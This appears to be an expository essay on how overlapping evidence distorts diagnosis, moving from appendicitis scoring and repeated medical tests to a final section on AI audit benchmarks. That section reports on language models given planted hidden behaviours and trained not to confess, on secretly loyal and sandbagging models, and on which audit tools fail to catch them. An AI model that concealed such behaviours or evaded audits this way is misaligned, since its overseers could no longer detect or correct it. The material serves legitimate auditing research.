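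Suppose, using invented figures, that the gut is disturbed in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of patients with non-specific pain, and that a disturbed gut causes each symptom 90% of the time. Nausea then occurs in 72% of patients with appendicitis and 18% of those with non-specific pain, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Loss of appetite has the same ratio, so multiplying the two gives 16 for the pair. But the two symptoms occur together in 64.8% of patients with appendicitis and 16.2% of the others, so the true ratio is still 4. The second symptom adds no evidence because the first already proves that the gut is disturbed.

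The Leeds trial had 85 patients with appendicitis and 149 with non-specific pain, which gives prior odds of 0.57. For a patient with both symptoms, the correct probability of appendicitis is 70%, but multiplying as if the symptoms were independent gives 90%. Appendicitis is the more likely diagnosis in both cases.

### When double counting changes the diagnosis

Fryback warned in 1978 that dependence does more harm as a program uses more findings, and that extra findings can therefore make its diagnoses worse. Extending the gut example shows how. Suppose the doctor also finds no tenderness over the appendix, and that this finding is independent of the gut symptoms and has a likelihood ratio of 1/10 for appendicitis. The correct probability of appendicitis then falls from 70% to 19%, however many symptoms the disturbed gut has caused. The table shows the probabilities we get by multiplying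 the likelihood ratios as if all the findings were independent.

| Gut symptoms | Gut symptoms alone (correct: 70%) | Gut symptoms without tenderness (correct: 19%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 19% |
| 2 | 90% | 48% |
| 3 | 97% | 78% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 98% |

If all the findings favour appendicitis, double counting only inflates the probability of a correct diagnosis. But if the overlapping symptoms conflict with an independent finding, they can outweigh it and reverse the diagnosis, as happens here when the third symptom is counted.

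Russek, Kronmal and Fisher studied the problem in 1983 with Monte Carlo simulations, which generate artificial patients at random from known probabilities. According to a summary by Schwartz and colleagues, assuming independence did not change the ranking of the diseases, but it made probabilities above 50% too high and those below 50% too low. These results cannot hold for every kind of overlap, because in the last column of the table the ranking reverses and a probability of 19% comes out too high. They are more plausible when the evidence for each disease overlaps to a similar degree.

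The title of Hilden's 1984 paper states its thesis: *Statistical diagnosis based on conditional independence does not require it*. Multiplying the symptoms' probabilities is sure to give correct results if the symptoms are independent within each disease, but it can also give correct results when they are dependent, if the errors cancel. In the gut example, the two symptoms occur together 1.25 times as often as multiplication predicts in appendicitis, and 5 times as often in non-specific pain. Dividing 5 by 1.25 gives the fourfold error in the likelihood ratio. If the two factors had been equal, the multiplied ratio would have been correct despite the dependence.

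A program that only has to name the most likely disease can tolerate even more error in its probabilities. The correct disease only has to receive the highest probability, even if that probability is unrealistically close to 1 (Patterson, 2001, *Naive Bayes*, lecture notes). *Idiot's Bayes* (Hand and Yu, 2001) reviews the evidence for the common belief that naive Bayes often classifies better than sophisticated rules, and for why it might do so.

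The Leeds system's accuracy figure counted a correct first choice the same whether the computer gave it 60% or 99.9%. De Dombal and colleagues reported only one figure about the probabilities themselves, an average of 84.7% for the diagnosis that proved correct. If the system had always given its first choice 100%, that average would have been 91.8%, so it was not certain of every diagnosis. But an average cannot show whether the probabilities were calibrated, for example whether nine in ten of the patients given a 90% probability of appendicitis had it.

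Schwartz and colleagues explain that a list of likely diseases can be useful even if the probabilities are wrong, but a doctor weighing a treatment's benefits and harms needs accurate probabilities. Suppose a surgeon operates only if appendicitis is at least 80% likely. The correct probability for the patient with nausea and no appetite is 70%, so the patient should wait, but a surgeon using the multiplied figure of 90% would operate.

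### How large the exaggeration can be

Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, measured ranking and calibration separately in three public sets of patient records. They turned each measurement into a yes-or-no finding, then used the same multiplication as the Leeds system, a method now usually called naive Bayes.

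They measured ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. For calibration, they compared the program's log odds for each patient with the actual outcome. The slope of this relationship is ideally 1, and a slope of 0.5 means the log odds are about twice as extreme as they should be.

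| Disease | Patients | Ranking | Slope | Slope after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 0.825 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.984 | 0.162 | 0.843 |
| Heart disease | 918 | 0.919 | 0.495 | 0.967 |

The program ranked the breast cancer patients best, and its probabilities for them were the worst. Where it gave a 99.9% probability of cancer, the fitted line implies about 72%. The 30 measurements in these records include the average radius, perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, which are three ways of measuring size. By the proportions that Garcia and colleagues report, a high value has a likelihood ratio of about 23 for radius and 27 each for perimeter and area. Multiplying the three gives about 17,000 for what is nearly a single fact. (Overlap may not explain the whole error, because the program also chose its cut-off points to separate sick from healthy patients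 as sharply as possible.)

The average probability did not reveal the problem, because the program's predictions were too extreme in both directions and the errors nearly cancelled. Its average predicted risk of breast cancer was 36.8%, and 37.3% of the patients had it.

### Shrinking the weights

In 1984 Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones proposed a way to keep the simple ratios but correct for their overlap. They took the logarithm of each likelihood ratio as the weight of that finding, so that adding weights is the same as multiplying ratios. They then used patients with known diagnoses to estimate how much of each weight to keep. The method is logistic regression, which fits the equation

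log posterior odds = a + b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + …

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the patient's findings and a is a constant that takes in the prior. If the findings are conditionally independent, each slope b should be close to 1. If they repeat one another, the regression gives them smaller slopes.

If three findings each have a likelihood ratio of 5, multiplying them gives 125. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.609, so the three weights add up to 4.83. If the fitted slope is 0.6 for all of them, the total falls to 2.90, a combined ratio of about 18. Each finding then counts as if its ratio were 2.6. With a prior of 10%, the posterior is 67% instead of 93%.

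Using the same slope for every finding makes the probabilities less extreme, but overlapping findings still count too much relative to independent ones. For the patient with three gut symptoms and no tenderness, a slope of 0.6 on all four findings lowers the probability of appendicitis only from 78% to 63%, so the diagnosis is still wrong. Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones therefore let the slopes differ. A slope of 1/3 for each gut symptom and 1 for the absence of tenderness gives the correct probability of 19%.

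Even separate slopes are a compromise. A slope of 1/3 is right for patients with all three gut symptoms, but if the doctor has asked only about nausea, it wrongly reduces the ratio from 4 to 1.6.

Many clinical scores skip the separate ratios and fit the regression directly to the findings. *Prognosis and prognostic research*, a guide to building such scores, gives one for the risk of nausea or vomiting after surgery:

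−2.28 + 1.27 (if female) + 0.65 (if there is a history of it or of motion sickness) + 0.72 (if a non-smoker) + 0.78 (if taking opioids after the operation).

The result is the log odds, which for a patient with all four traits is 1.14, or a risk of about 76%. The regression has already adjusted each number for the others, so adding them does not double count the way adding unadjusted weights would.

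Other researchers dealt with overlap before calculating anything. According to *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013), the developers of Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, grouped obviously dependent findings, such as the size and distribution of areas of dead tissue. *Using Belief Functions for Uncertainty Management and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) reports that leaving out some dependent laboratory results slightly improved another program's diagnoses. Schwartz and colleagues modelled the shared causes. Their program for appendicitis had six diseases, 19 symptoms and 32 intermediate conditions such as the disturbed gut. But nobody had measured how often each disease caused these conditions, so the researchers relied on one expert's estimates.

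In *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, Gammerman and Thatcher used hospital records of acute abdominal pain to estimate the probabilities of nine diagnoses without treating symptoms as independent. This requires enough past patients with the relevant combinations of symptoms, and people originally assumed independence because such patients were hard to find in sufficient numbers.

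Shrinking the weights requires less data, but it still requires patients with known diagnoses whose findings were all recorded together. Surgeons in Leeds could usually establish the diagnosis by operating. No such check exists for some laboratory tests, or for models of AI consciousness that assume their indicators are independent.

The corrected probabilities also need testing on patients who were not used in the fitting, because a regression can adapt to chance patterns in its own data. Garcia and colleagues repeatedly fitted the correction to nine tenths of the patients and tested it on the rest, and the slopes were still below 1. A hospital that sees different patients would have to test the corrected probabilities again, since both the frequency of a disturbed gut and the overlap it causes may differ there.

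## Repeated and combined medical tests

The evidence from two laboratory tests for the same disease can overlap as much as the evidence from two symptoms. Doctors who get a positive result often order a second test, or repeat the first, and count the new result as separate evidence. The new result adds less if both tests tend to give wrong results for the same patients, and the accuracy of each test alone doesn't show whether they do.

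A test's sensitivity is the probability that someone with the disease tests positive, and its specificity is the probability that someone without the disease tests negative. The three tests on one blood sample in an earlier example each had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, so each positive result had a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1, or 8. A negative result would have a ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

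### Why two tests fail in the same patients

The tests may use the same specimen. Keter, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis*, give the example of three laboratory tests that detect tuberculosis bacteria in sputum. Patients with many bacteria are more likely to test positive on all three, and the results are probably more strongly correlated if the tests use one sample. Healthy people can also get false positives on several tests from a single cause, as with the harmless substance that triggered all three blood tests.

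Using separate specimens does not make two tests' errors independent if the tests respond to the same biological target. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of HIV tests, two of which detect antibodies to the proteins p24 and gp120. The body's responses to these proteins are closely related, so someone with too few antibodies for one test to detect may well have too few for the other.

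Mild disease is hard for almost any test to detect. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) gives the example of parasites in stool, which are easier to find under a microscope when there are more of them. If another test also works better in severe cases, both will miss the same mild ones.

Occasionally the errors of two tests are negatively correlated. Some researchers believe that the skin test for tuberculosis is less sensitive in severely ill patients, who are the most likely to test positive on sputum. Two such tests tend to miss different patients, so together they find more cases than they would if their errors were independent.

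### How much a second positive result adds

Dendukuri and Joseph measure the overlap with a formula that they credit to a 1985 paper by Vacek. For two tests with sensitivities Se₁ and Se₂ and specificities Sp₁ and Sp₂,

P(both positive given disease) = Se₁ × Se₂ + c

P(both positive given no disease) = (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) + d.

The covariances c and d measure how much more often both tests are positive than independence predicts, c among the sick and d among the healthy. If both are zero, the tests are conditionally independent. A positive c also makes two negatives more likely by the same amount, and makes each mixed result less likely.

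The covariances have upper limits, because two tests cannot both be positive more often than either one is:

c ≤ min(Se₁, Se₂) − Se₁ × Se₂

d ≤ min(Sp₁, Sp₂) − Sp₁ × Sp₂.

For two tests that each have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the covariance between their results can be at most 0.16 among people with the condition and 0.09 among people without it. If both covariances reach these limits, the second test always gives the same result as the first and adds no information.

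Suppose instead that c is 0.08 and d is 0.04, roughly half of what is possible. The likelihood ratio for two positives is then

(0.64 + 0.08) / (0.01 + 0.04) = 14.4,

whereas independence would give 0.64/0.01, or 64. In a population of 10,000 with 500 sick people, independence predicts that 320 sick and 95 healthy people will test positive twice. With the covariances, 360 sick and 475 healthy people do. The table gives the results from a prior of 5%.

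| Results | Ratio if independent | Actual ratio | Posterior if independent | Actual posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two positives | 64 | 14.4 | 77% | 43% |
| One of each | 1.8 | 1.6 | 9% | 8% |
| Two negatives | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The first positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8, but the second contributes a factor of only 1.8 (14.4/8), because half of the healthy people who tested positive the first time do so again, instead of the tenth expected if the tests were independent.

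Only the covariance among the healthy weakens the evidence from two positives. Covariance among the sick alone would raise the ratio to 72, because more of them would test positive twice, while covariance among the healthy alone would lower it to 12.8. For two negatives, covariance among the sick weakens the evidence. Doctors therefore need to know about shared false positives when confirming a disease and shared false negatives when ruling one out.

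Clinics often combine two test results into one diagnosis by a fixed rule. In serial testing, which is meant to avoid false alarms, only people who test positive take the second test, and they count as ill only if that is positive too. In the example, independence predicts a specificity of 99%, but the true figure is 95%. The alternative, meant to miss fewer cases, is to count anyone with at least one positive result as ill. Its true sensitivity is 88%, rather than the predicted 96%. As Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) point out in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, positive dependence makes each rule less effective at what it is chosen to do.

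### A stool test taken twice

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) includes data that show the effect in real patients. The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) detects traces of blood in stool, which can be a sign of bowel cancer. In Oxford, 1,309 patients with symptoms took it twice, and hospital records later showed that ten of them had cancer.

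| Results of the two FITs | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 8 | 63 |
| Only the first positive | 1 | 66 |
| Only the second positive | 0 | 48 |
| Both negative | 1 | 1,122 |

Of the 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the two results were independent, about 11 patients (129 × 111/1,299) would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. Bleeding from another cause may be one explanation, since it can cause a positive result on both tests.

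The covariances in these data are 0.08 for patients with cancer and 0.04 for the others, the same as in the worked example. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of the two tests gives about 85, but the actual ratio for two positives is about 16. A ratio of 85 would mean that about 40% of patients with two positives had cancer, but only 8 of the 71 did, or 11%.

Fanshawe and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a repeat test would find cancers that the first one missed. The first FIT detected nine of the ten cancers. If the tests were independent, counting a positive result on either one would raise the sensitivity from 90% to 99%, but the second FIT missed the same patient as the first. A single missed patient is weak evidence, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined sensitivity runs from 60% to 98%. The finding about shared false alarms is based on much larger numbers.

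### How far practice has followed

In 2001, Dendukuri and Joseph cited four papers, from Fryback's in 1978 to one in 1997, as showing that estimates are biased unless they allow for dependence. Fanshawe and colleagues call conditional independence a strong assumption in their review. They describe 1980s work by Hershey and colleagues showing that, for some combinations of tests, doing the second one makes the outcome worse. Their reference list also includes a 2009 paper titled *Correlation between serial tests made disease probability estimates erroneous*.

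Replacing the independence assumption requires data that are often missing. If one study evaluated the first test and another the second, nobody has recorded both results for the same patients. Fanshawe and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible covariances in that case. They also ask researchers who have both results to publish them in a table like the one above, which is enough to calculate the dependence.

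*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) assumes independence in its main model of COVID-19 testing. The model combines a rapid antigen test (sensitivity 70%, specificity 97%) with the slower PCR test (90% and 98%). If everyone who tests positive on the rapid test then takes a PCR test, and only those positive on both count as infected, the model gives a combined specificity of 99.94%. Among 100,000 travellers, 50 of them infected, the two tests would find 32 infections and produce 60 false positives.

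The count of 60 false positives is right only if PCR is wrong for 2% of the people who had a false alarm on the rapid test, the same rate as for anyone else. If PCR were wrong for 10% of them, there would be 300 false positives. The two tests detect different parts of the virus, which makes shared false alarms less likely, but a mix-up of patients or a contaminated swab could still cause them.

Infections that both tests miss are a more serious worry. When PCR follows a negative rapid test, the model predicts that the pair will detect 97% of infections, compared with 90% for PCR alone. But both tests are more likely to miss an infection with little virus. If the rapid test detects only infections that PCR would also find, the pair still detects only 90%.

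Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge the independence assumption as a limitation and say they had no reliable data on dependence. They explore dependence in a supplement, and their web tool lets users enter it. But health officials in Somalia, where PCR was scarce, used the tool to consider giving people two rapid tests. In some cases both tests would be the same product, which is when independence is least plausible.

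*Bayesian updating and sequential testing* (Balayla, 2022) provides tables of how many times to repeat a single test. If each positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8 and the prior is 5%, the formula behind the tables implies that three positives are enough to raise the probability of disease to 95%. Balayla concedes that repeats under the same conditions may not be independent and says that a different test would be more reliable. This reservation matters more than the tables, because if just 1% of healthy people have something in their bodies that always sets off the test, no number of positives can raise the probability above 84%.

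### When no test shows the truth

The bowel cancer study could use later hospital records as a reference standard, but many infections have no such standard. Dendukuri and Joseph analysed tests of 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada for the intestinal worm *Strongyloides*. Stool examination found the worm in 40 of them (25%), while a blood test was positive in 125 (77%).

The data fit exactly if the stool examination is perfect and the blood test gives many false alarms, or if the blood test is perfect and the stool examination misses most infections. Infinitely many other explanations fit equally well. Two tests can give four combinations of results, but the counts must add up to 162 people, so any three determine the fourth. Three counts are too few to determine the unknowns, of which there are at least five: the share of people infected and the sensitivity and specificity of each test.

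More tests provide more facts. Latent class analysis uses them to estimate the accuracy of every test without knowing who is ill. It assumes that the patients belong to two hidden ("latent") groups, the sick and the healthy, and in its simplest form that the tests are independent within each group. The probability of any combination of results is then a sum of two products. For three positives it is

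π × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃),

where π is the prevalence, the share of patients who are ill. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce how often each combination occurred. Three tests have seven separate facts and seven unknowns, so this is just possible.

The method relies heavily on independence, because it treats all agreement between tests as a sign of the disease. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas for three tests and says the estimates "clearly have no basis" if independence fails. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, describe how two poor tests that share their errors can appear accurate because they agree, while a better test without those errors appears poor because it differs from them.

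### Five tests for melioidosis

*Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* (Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues, 2010) applied the method to melioidosis, a life-threatening bacterial infection common in northeast Thailand. The usual reference standard is culture, which means growing the bacteria from a patient's blood or other samples. A positive culture is practically certain proof of infection, since healthy people do not carry the bacteria. But doctors often diagnosed melioidosis in patients whose cultures were negative.

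Using culture as the reference standard makes other tests look worse than they are. Limmathurotsakul and colleagues imagine 1,000 infected and 1,000 uninfected people. Culture detects 60% of the infections, and a new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. The 400 infected people whom culture misses count as healthy, so the new test's correct positives among them count as false alarms. Its specificity therefore appears to be 69%.

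The real study had 320 patients with suspected melioidosis, each with a culture and four antibody tests. Five tests can give 32 combinations of results. Limmathurotsakul and colleagues first assumed that all five were independent within each group. The best-fitting model had a prevalence of 61% and sensitivities of 60.9% for culture and 73.0%, 80.4%, 91.1% and 77.1% for the antibody tests. Since culture gives no false positives, the predicted number of patients positive on everything is

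320 × 0.61 × 0.609 × 0.730 × 0.804 × 0.911 × 0.771 ≈ 49.

There were 69 such patients. To see whether this could be chance, the researchers generated 20,000 artificial data sets from the model, and only 298 (1.5%) had 69 or more. They then let the four antibody tests depend on one another among infected patients, which is plausible because all four respond to the same immune reaction. With the revised model, 24% of the artificial data sets had at least 69.

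| Estimate | Culture as the truth | All tests independent | Antibody tests dependent among the infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 37.2% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Sensitivity of culture | 100% | 60.9% | 60.2% |
| Specificity of haemagglutination test | 63.7% | 87.7% | 83.9% |
| Specificity of IgM test | 48.8% | 65.5% | 62.0% |
| Specificity of IgG test | 49.3% | 77.5% | 74.1% |
| Specificity of ELISA | 73.1% | 99.4% | 97.9% |

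Most of the change comes from no longer treating culture as error-free. Allowing for dependence lowered the estimated sensitivity and specificity of every antibody test, but by less than four percentage points. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, similarly concludes that wrongly assuming independence is still much better than wrongly assuming that one test is perfect.

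Small changes in a specificity near 100% can matter a great deal, however. The ELISA, an antibody test that uses a purified bacterial component, has a likelihood ratio of 3 if culture is the truth. With independent tests the ratio is about 130, and with dependent ones it is about 36. (Neither of the last two is precise, because the specificity could be several points lower.)

Limmathurotsakul and colleagues checked the estimated prevalence against the patients' medical histories. They counted 37% of the patients as definite cases and another 11% as probable, for example because of typical abscesses on an ultrasound scan. A further 26% were possible cases. The true prevalence should therefore lie between 48% and 74%. Both the final estimate of 61.6% and the 61.0% from the model that assumed independence fall within this range, so this check can't be used to choose between them.

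### A false epidemic of tuberculosis

Assuming independence did far more harm in the tuberculosis data that Keter and colleagues analysed. The data came from a screening programme in a rural district of KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, where 4,976 people with symptoms or an abnormal chest X-ray gave sputum samples. The programme used six tests: a question about symptoms, a radiologist's reading of the X-ray, readings of the same X-ray by two versions of one computer program, a genetic test of the sputum and a sputum culture. Only 75 people were positive on either sputum test.

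Keter and colleagues tried several assumptions about which tests depend on one another:

| Dependence allowed | Prevalence | Sensitivity of culture | Specificity of newer X-ray program | Misfit (deviance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 11.5% | 98.4% | 5,205.7 |
| Among the sick only | 20.5% | 5.6% | 98.9% | 5,025.0 |
| Among the sick and the healthy | 1.1% | 76.1% | 82.6% | 5,017.3 |

If the tests were independent, about 930 of the people screened would have tuberculosis, and culture would miss nearly nine in ten cases. In the final model, the estimated number with tuberculosis falls to about 55.

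The 930 people were probably those with abnormal X-rays, whether or not they had tuberculosis. The two versions of the program flagged 1,028 and 898 people, and the radiologist flagged even more. Scars from old tuberculosis, pneumonia and chronic lung disease can look suspicious on an X-ray, so the three readings often agree in flagging people who don't currently have tuberculosis. If the readings are assumed to be independent, only the illness itself can explain this agreement, so the analysis would count people with damaged lungs as having tuberculosis.

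Allowing for dependence only among the sick, as in the melioidosis study, made the estimate slightly worse. The rarity of tuberculosis also helps explain the large error. When only one person in a hundred is ill, even a modest rate of shared false positives produces many more people with agreeing positive results than the disease does. In the melioidosis study, by contrast, most patients were infected.

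Keter and colleagues rejected the figure of 18.6% as unrealistic. The fit statistics alone were a weaker reason to doubt it. Allowing for dependence among the sick reduced one measure of misfit by 181. Adding dependence among the healthy reduced it by only another 8, although the estimated prevalence fell from 20.5% to 1.1%. A second measure, based on the difference between predicted and observed counts, improved more clearly, from 86 to 68.

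### Models that fit equally well

Albert and Dodd (2004) had warned of this problem in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showing that estimates of accuracy and prevalence can still be biased if researchers allow for the wrong kind of dependence. With only a few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which one is right. Hardly any study uses as many as ten tests, and *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that with ten or fewer it is typically very difficult to distinguish two common forms of dependence.

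Keter and colleagues give an example of such disagreement from a study of 749 children in Cape Town hospitals. The estimated sensitivity of culture for childhood tuberculosis was 99.9% when the four tests in the study were assumed to be independent, but 60%, 69% and 75% in three analyses that allowed for dependence among them. These analyses modelled the dependence differently, and the one that gave 60% also adjusted for the children's age, HIV status, malnutrition and contact with tuberculosis at home, which may explain part of the gap. When Keter and colleagues also let the skin test and the X-ray depend on each other among healthy children, the estimate rose to 88%. The uncertainty intervals of the four estimates that allow for dependence overlap, so the data do not rule out any of them.

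Researchers often start by assuming that the tests are independent, then look for pairs that agree more than the model predicts. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tried this approach on 504,000 artificial data sets. Each had results from four tests, of which only tests 1 and 2 were dependent on each other among the sick. The most common method, a plot of the correlations the model left unexplained, flagged that pair 12% of the time and flagged tests 3 and 4, which were independent, 65% of the time.

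This probably happens because the independence model attributes the extra agreement between tests 1 and 2 to the disease, and so overestimates their sensitivity. The model's hidden group would then partly reflect whatever those two tests share, so the ordinary agreement between tests 3 and 4 would no longer fit. The plots showed that something was wrong in 74% of cases, but they were less reliable at showing what it was.

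Okkaoglu and colleagues (2026) tried including a dependence term for every possible pair of tests and shrinking the unnecessary terms towards zero. This worked reasonably well when the dependence was confined to either the sick or the healthy. With more complex dependence, the calculation often failed to converge. Their models did much better when they specified in advance which tests were dependent, so knowing how the tests work is still more useful than searching the results for dependence.

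Dependence is not always a serious problem. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated shared causes of various strengths and found that ignoring them generally caused little bias, even when the causes were moderately strong. *Biomarker accuracy estimation allowing for conditional dependence* detected dependence between tests for Alzheimer's disease, but allowing for it barely changed the estimates. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, which compared ways of identifying a genetic variant, found no convincing sign of shared errors. These results make it reasonable to start by assuming independence, but they do not show that the assumption is safe for a new set of tests.

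In a conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, Asselineau and colleagues write that different assumptions about dependence can give inconsistent estimates, and that thorough checks are rare in practice. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* follows better practice. It first assumes that four methods of finding pneumonia cases in hospital records are independent, then adds dependence between the methods most likely to overlap.

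### Establishing the truth for some patients

According to *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd later found that applying a reference standard to even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. AI researchers can create cases with a known answer by planting a behaviour in a model, but in medicine, establishing the truth usually requires a biopsy, an operation or months of follow-up.

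Doctors normally order a reference standard, such as a biopsy or a scan, only after a positive test. Fanshawe and colleagues explain that if people who are negative on both tests never get the reference standard, nobody can count the cases that both tests missed. Confirming more positive results doesn't reveal these cases, so researchers also have to examine some of the people who tested negative on every test.

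## Audit tools tried on models with planted behaviours

AI researchers can make their own confirmed cases by training a model to misbehave in a known way and then checking whether an audit detects it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) did this with 56 models. It is the nearest AI counterpart to a trial of several medical tests on patients whose diagnosis is known.

Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only praise to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

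All 56 models started from Llama 3.3 70B, a public language model. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it (mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones) and others on 40,000 invented documents describing an AI system that has it.

Many of these models confessed to the planted behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report confessions on about 9% of test prompts for models trained on demonstrations and 51% for models trained on documents. They therefore used two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method trains a model to imitate answers with the confession removed. The stronger method, KTO, also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

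The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. At the end of each investigation it listed up to ten guesses, and a second model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each target model and configuration, or 11,648 investigations in total.

### The tools and their success rates

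Most of the tools give the auditor an unusual way to question the target:

- In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's answer, such as "my real goal is to", and the target continues.
- In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own.
- In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation.
- Petri, an older automated auditor, puts the target through prepared scenarios, and the investigator reads summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations.

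The first three tools also have automated versions, in which another model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once. Five further tools use the target's activations. Three translate the activations into topics, single words or sentences. The other two use steering, which alters the activations to push the target towards honesty or confession.

| Tool added to chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
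| None | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, not automated | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The activation tools helped only on the easiest targets. On models trained on documents with the milder concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on demonstrations, the success rate stayed at about 34% with the milder concealment, and with KTO it fell 3.8 points below the rate for chat alone.

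### Failures that the tools share

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the tools but did not calculate how often two of them fail on the same model. Their results by type of training show that the failures overlap. The tools' average success rate was 51.3% on models trained on documents with the milder concealment, and 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with KTO. In the harder group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

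Automated text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the other models. The way a behaviour was planted and concealed is a shared cause of failure, much as mild disease is when several medical tests miss the same patient.

The three best tools miss planted behaviours 42.0%, 46.8% and 48.4% of the time. If their failures were independent, all three would miss the same behaviour 9.5% of the time. But in the hardest group, a tool of average strength misses 77.8% of the time, so three such tools would all miss 47% of the time (0.778³), even if their failures were independent within that group.

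Other studies have found several methods failing together. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), for example, reports that five techniques all had a detection rate of zero on models trained to secretly serve a particular party when the auditor did not know which party it was. Detection rose modestly once the auditor knew. Since all five failed for lack of the same fact, five clean results were hardly more reassuring than one.

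*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exercise with models trained to sandbag, or hide their abilities during tests. Ten detection methods, including prompting, internal measurements and further training, failed to identify these models reliably.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with planted behaviours to five clean twins. For each of ten ways of provoking the behaviour, the planted model and its twin showed it at indistinguishable rates. Each result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and multiplying ten of them still gives about 1.

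Kane and colleagues' own method did separate all five pairs. It trains a small part of the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, and a model that already has the behaviour learns them faster. They argue that because the method works so differently from other tools, combining it with them should give more confidence. That is plausible, as it was for the blood test that the harmless substance could not affect. But they did not measure whether their method misses the same models as other tools. An auditor also has to suspect the right behaviour before using it.

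### Behaviours that only some tools find

Some tools in AuditBench complement each other. For the models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, the investigator identified the behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, against 17 with chat alone. For the models that withhold information to protect animals, the investigator identified it in 37 runs with Petri's summaries, against 60 with chat alone.

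The second result seems odd because the investigator could chat in both configurations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators who read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and that half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri. Two separate investigations should therefore work better than one with both sources. The table estimates how often at least one of two investigations would succeed, assuming that all four models with a given behaviour are equally difficult to audit.

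| Two separate investigations | Protects animals | Defers to users |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone, twice | 99.6% | 46% |
| Chat alone, then Petri | 97% | 74% |
| Petri, twice | 82% | 87% |

These estimates are too high if the four models differ in difficulty. The 17 successes with chat alone might have come from all 16 runs on one deferential model and one run on another. A second investigation with chat would then raise the success rate only from 27% to 28%.

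Results for single models show that the tools partly overlap and partly complement each other. One model was trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation, and chat alone revealed this in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders, which translate activations into topics, raised the count to 8. Activation oracles, which describe activations in sentences, raised it to 14, and automated prefilling and text completion each raised it to 15. All four tools may have picked up traces of the same training documents, so their results may not be independent confirmations.

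None of the activation tools helped with the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. With automated user sampling, in which the target writes users' messages, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs when it was planted with documents and in 14 of 16 when it was planted with demonstrations, both with the milder concealment. The target invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how it treated them.

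### From average success to joint outcomes

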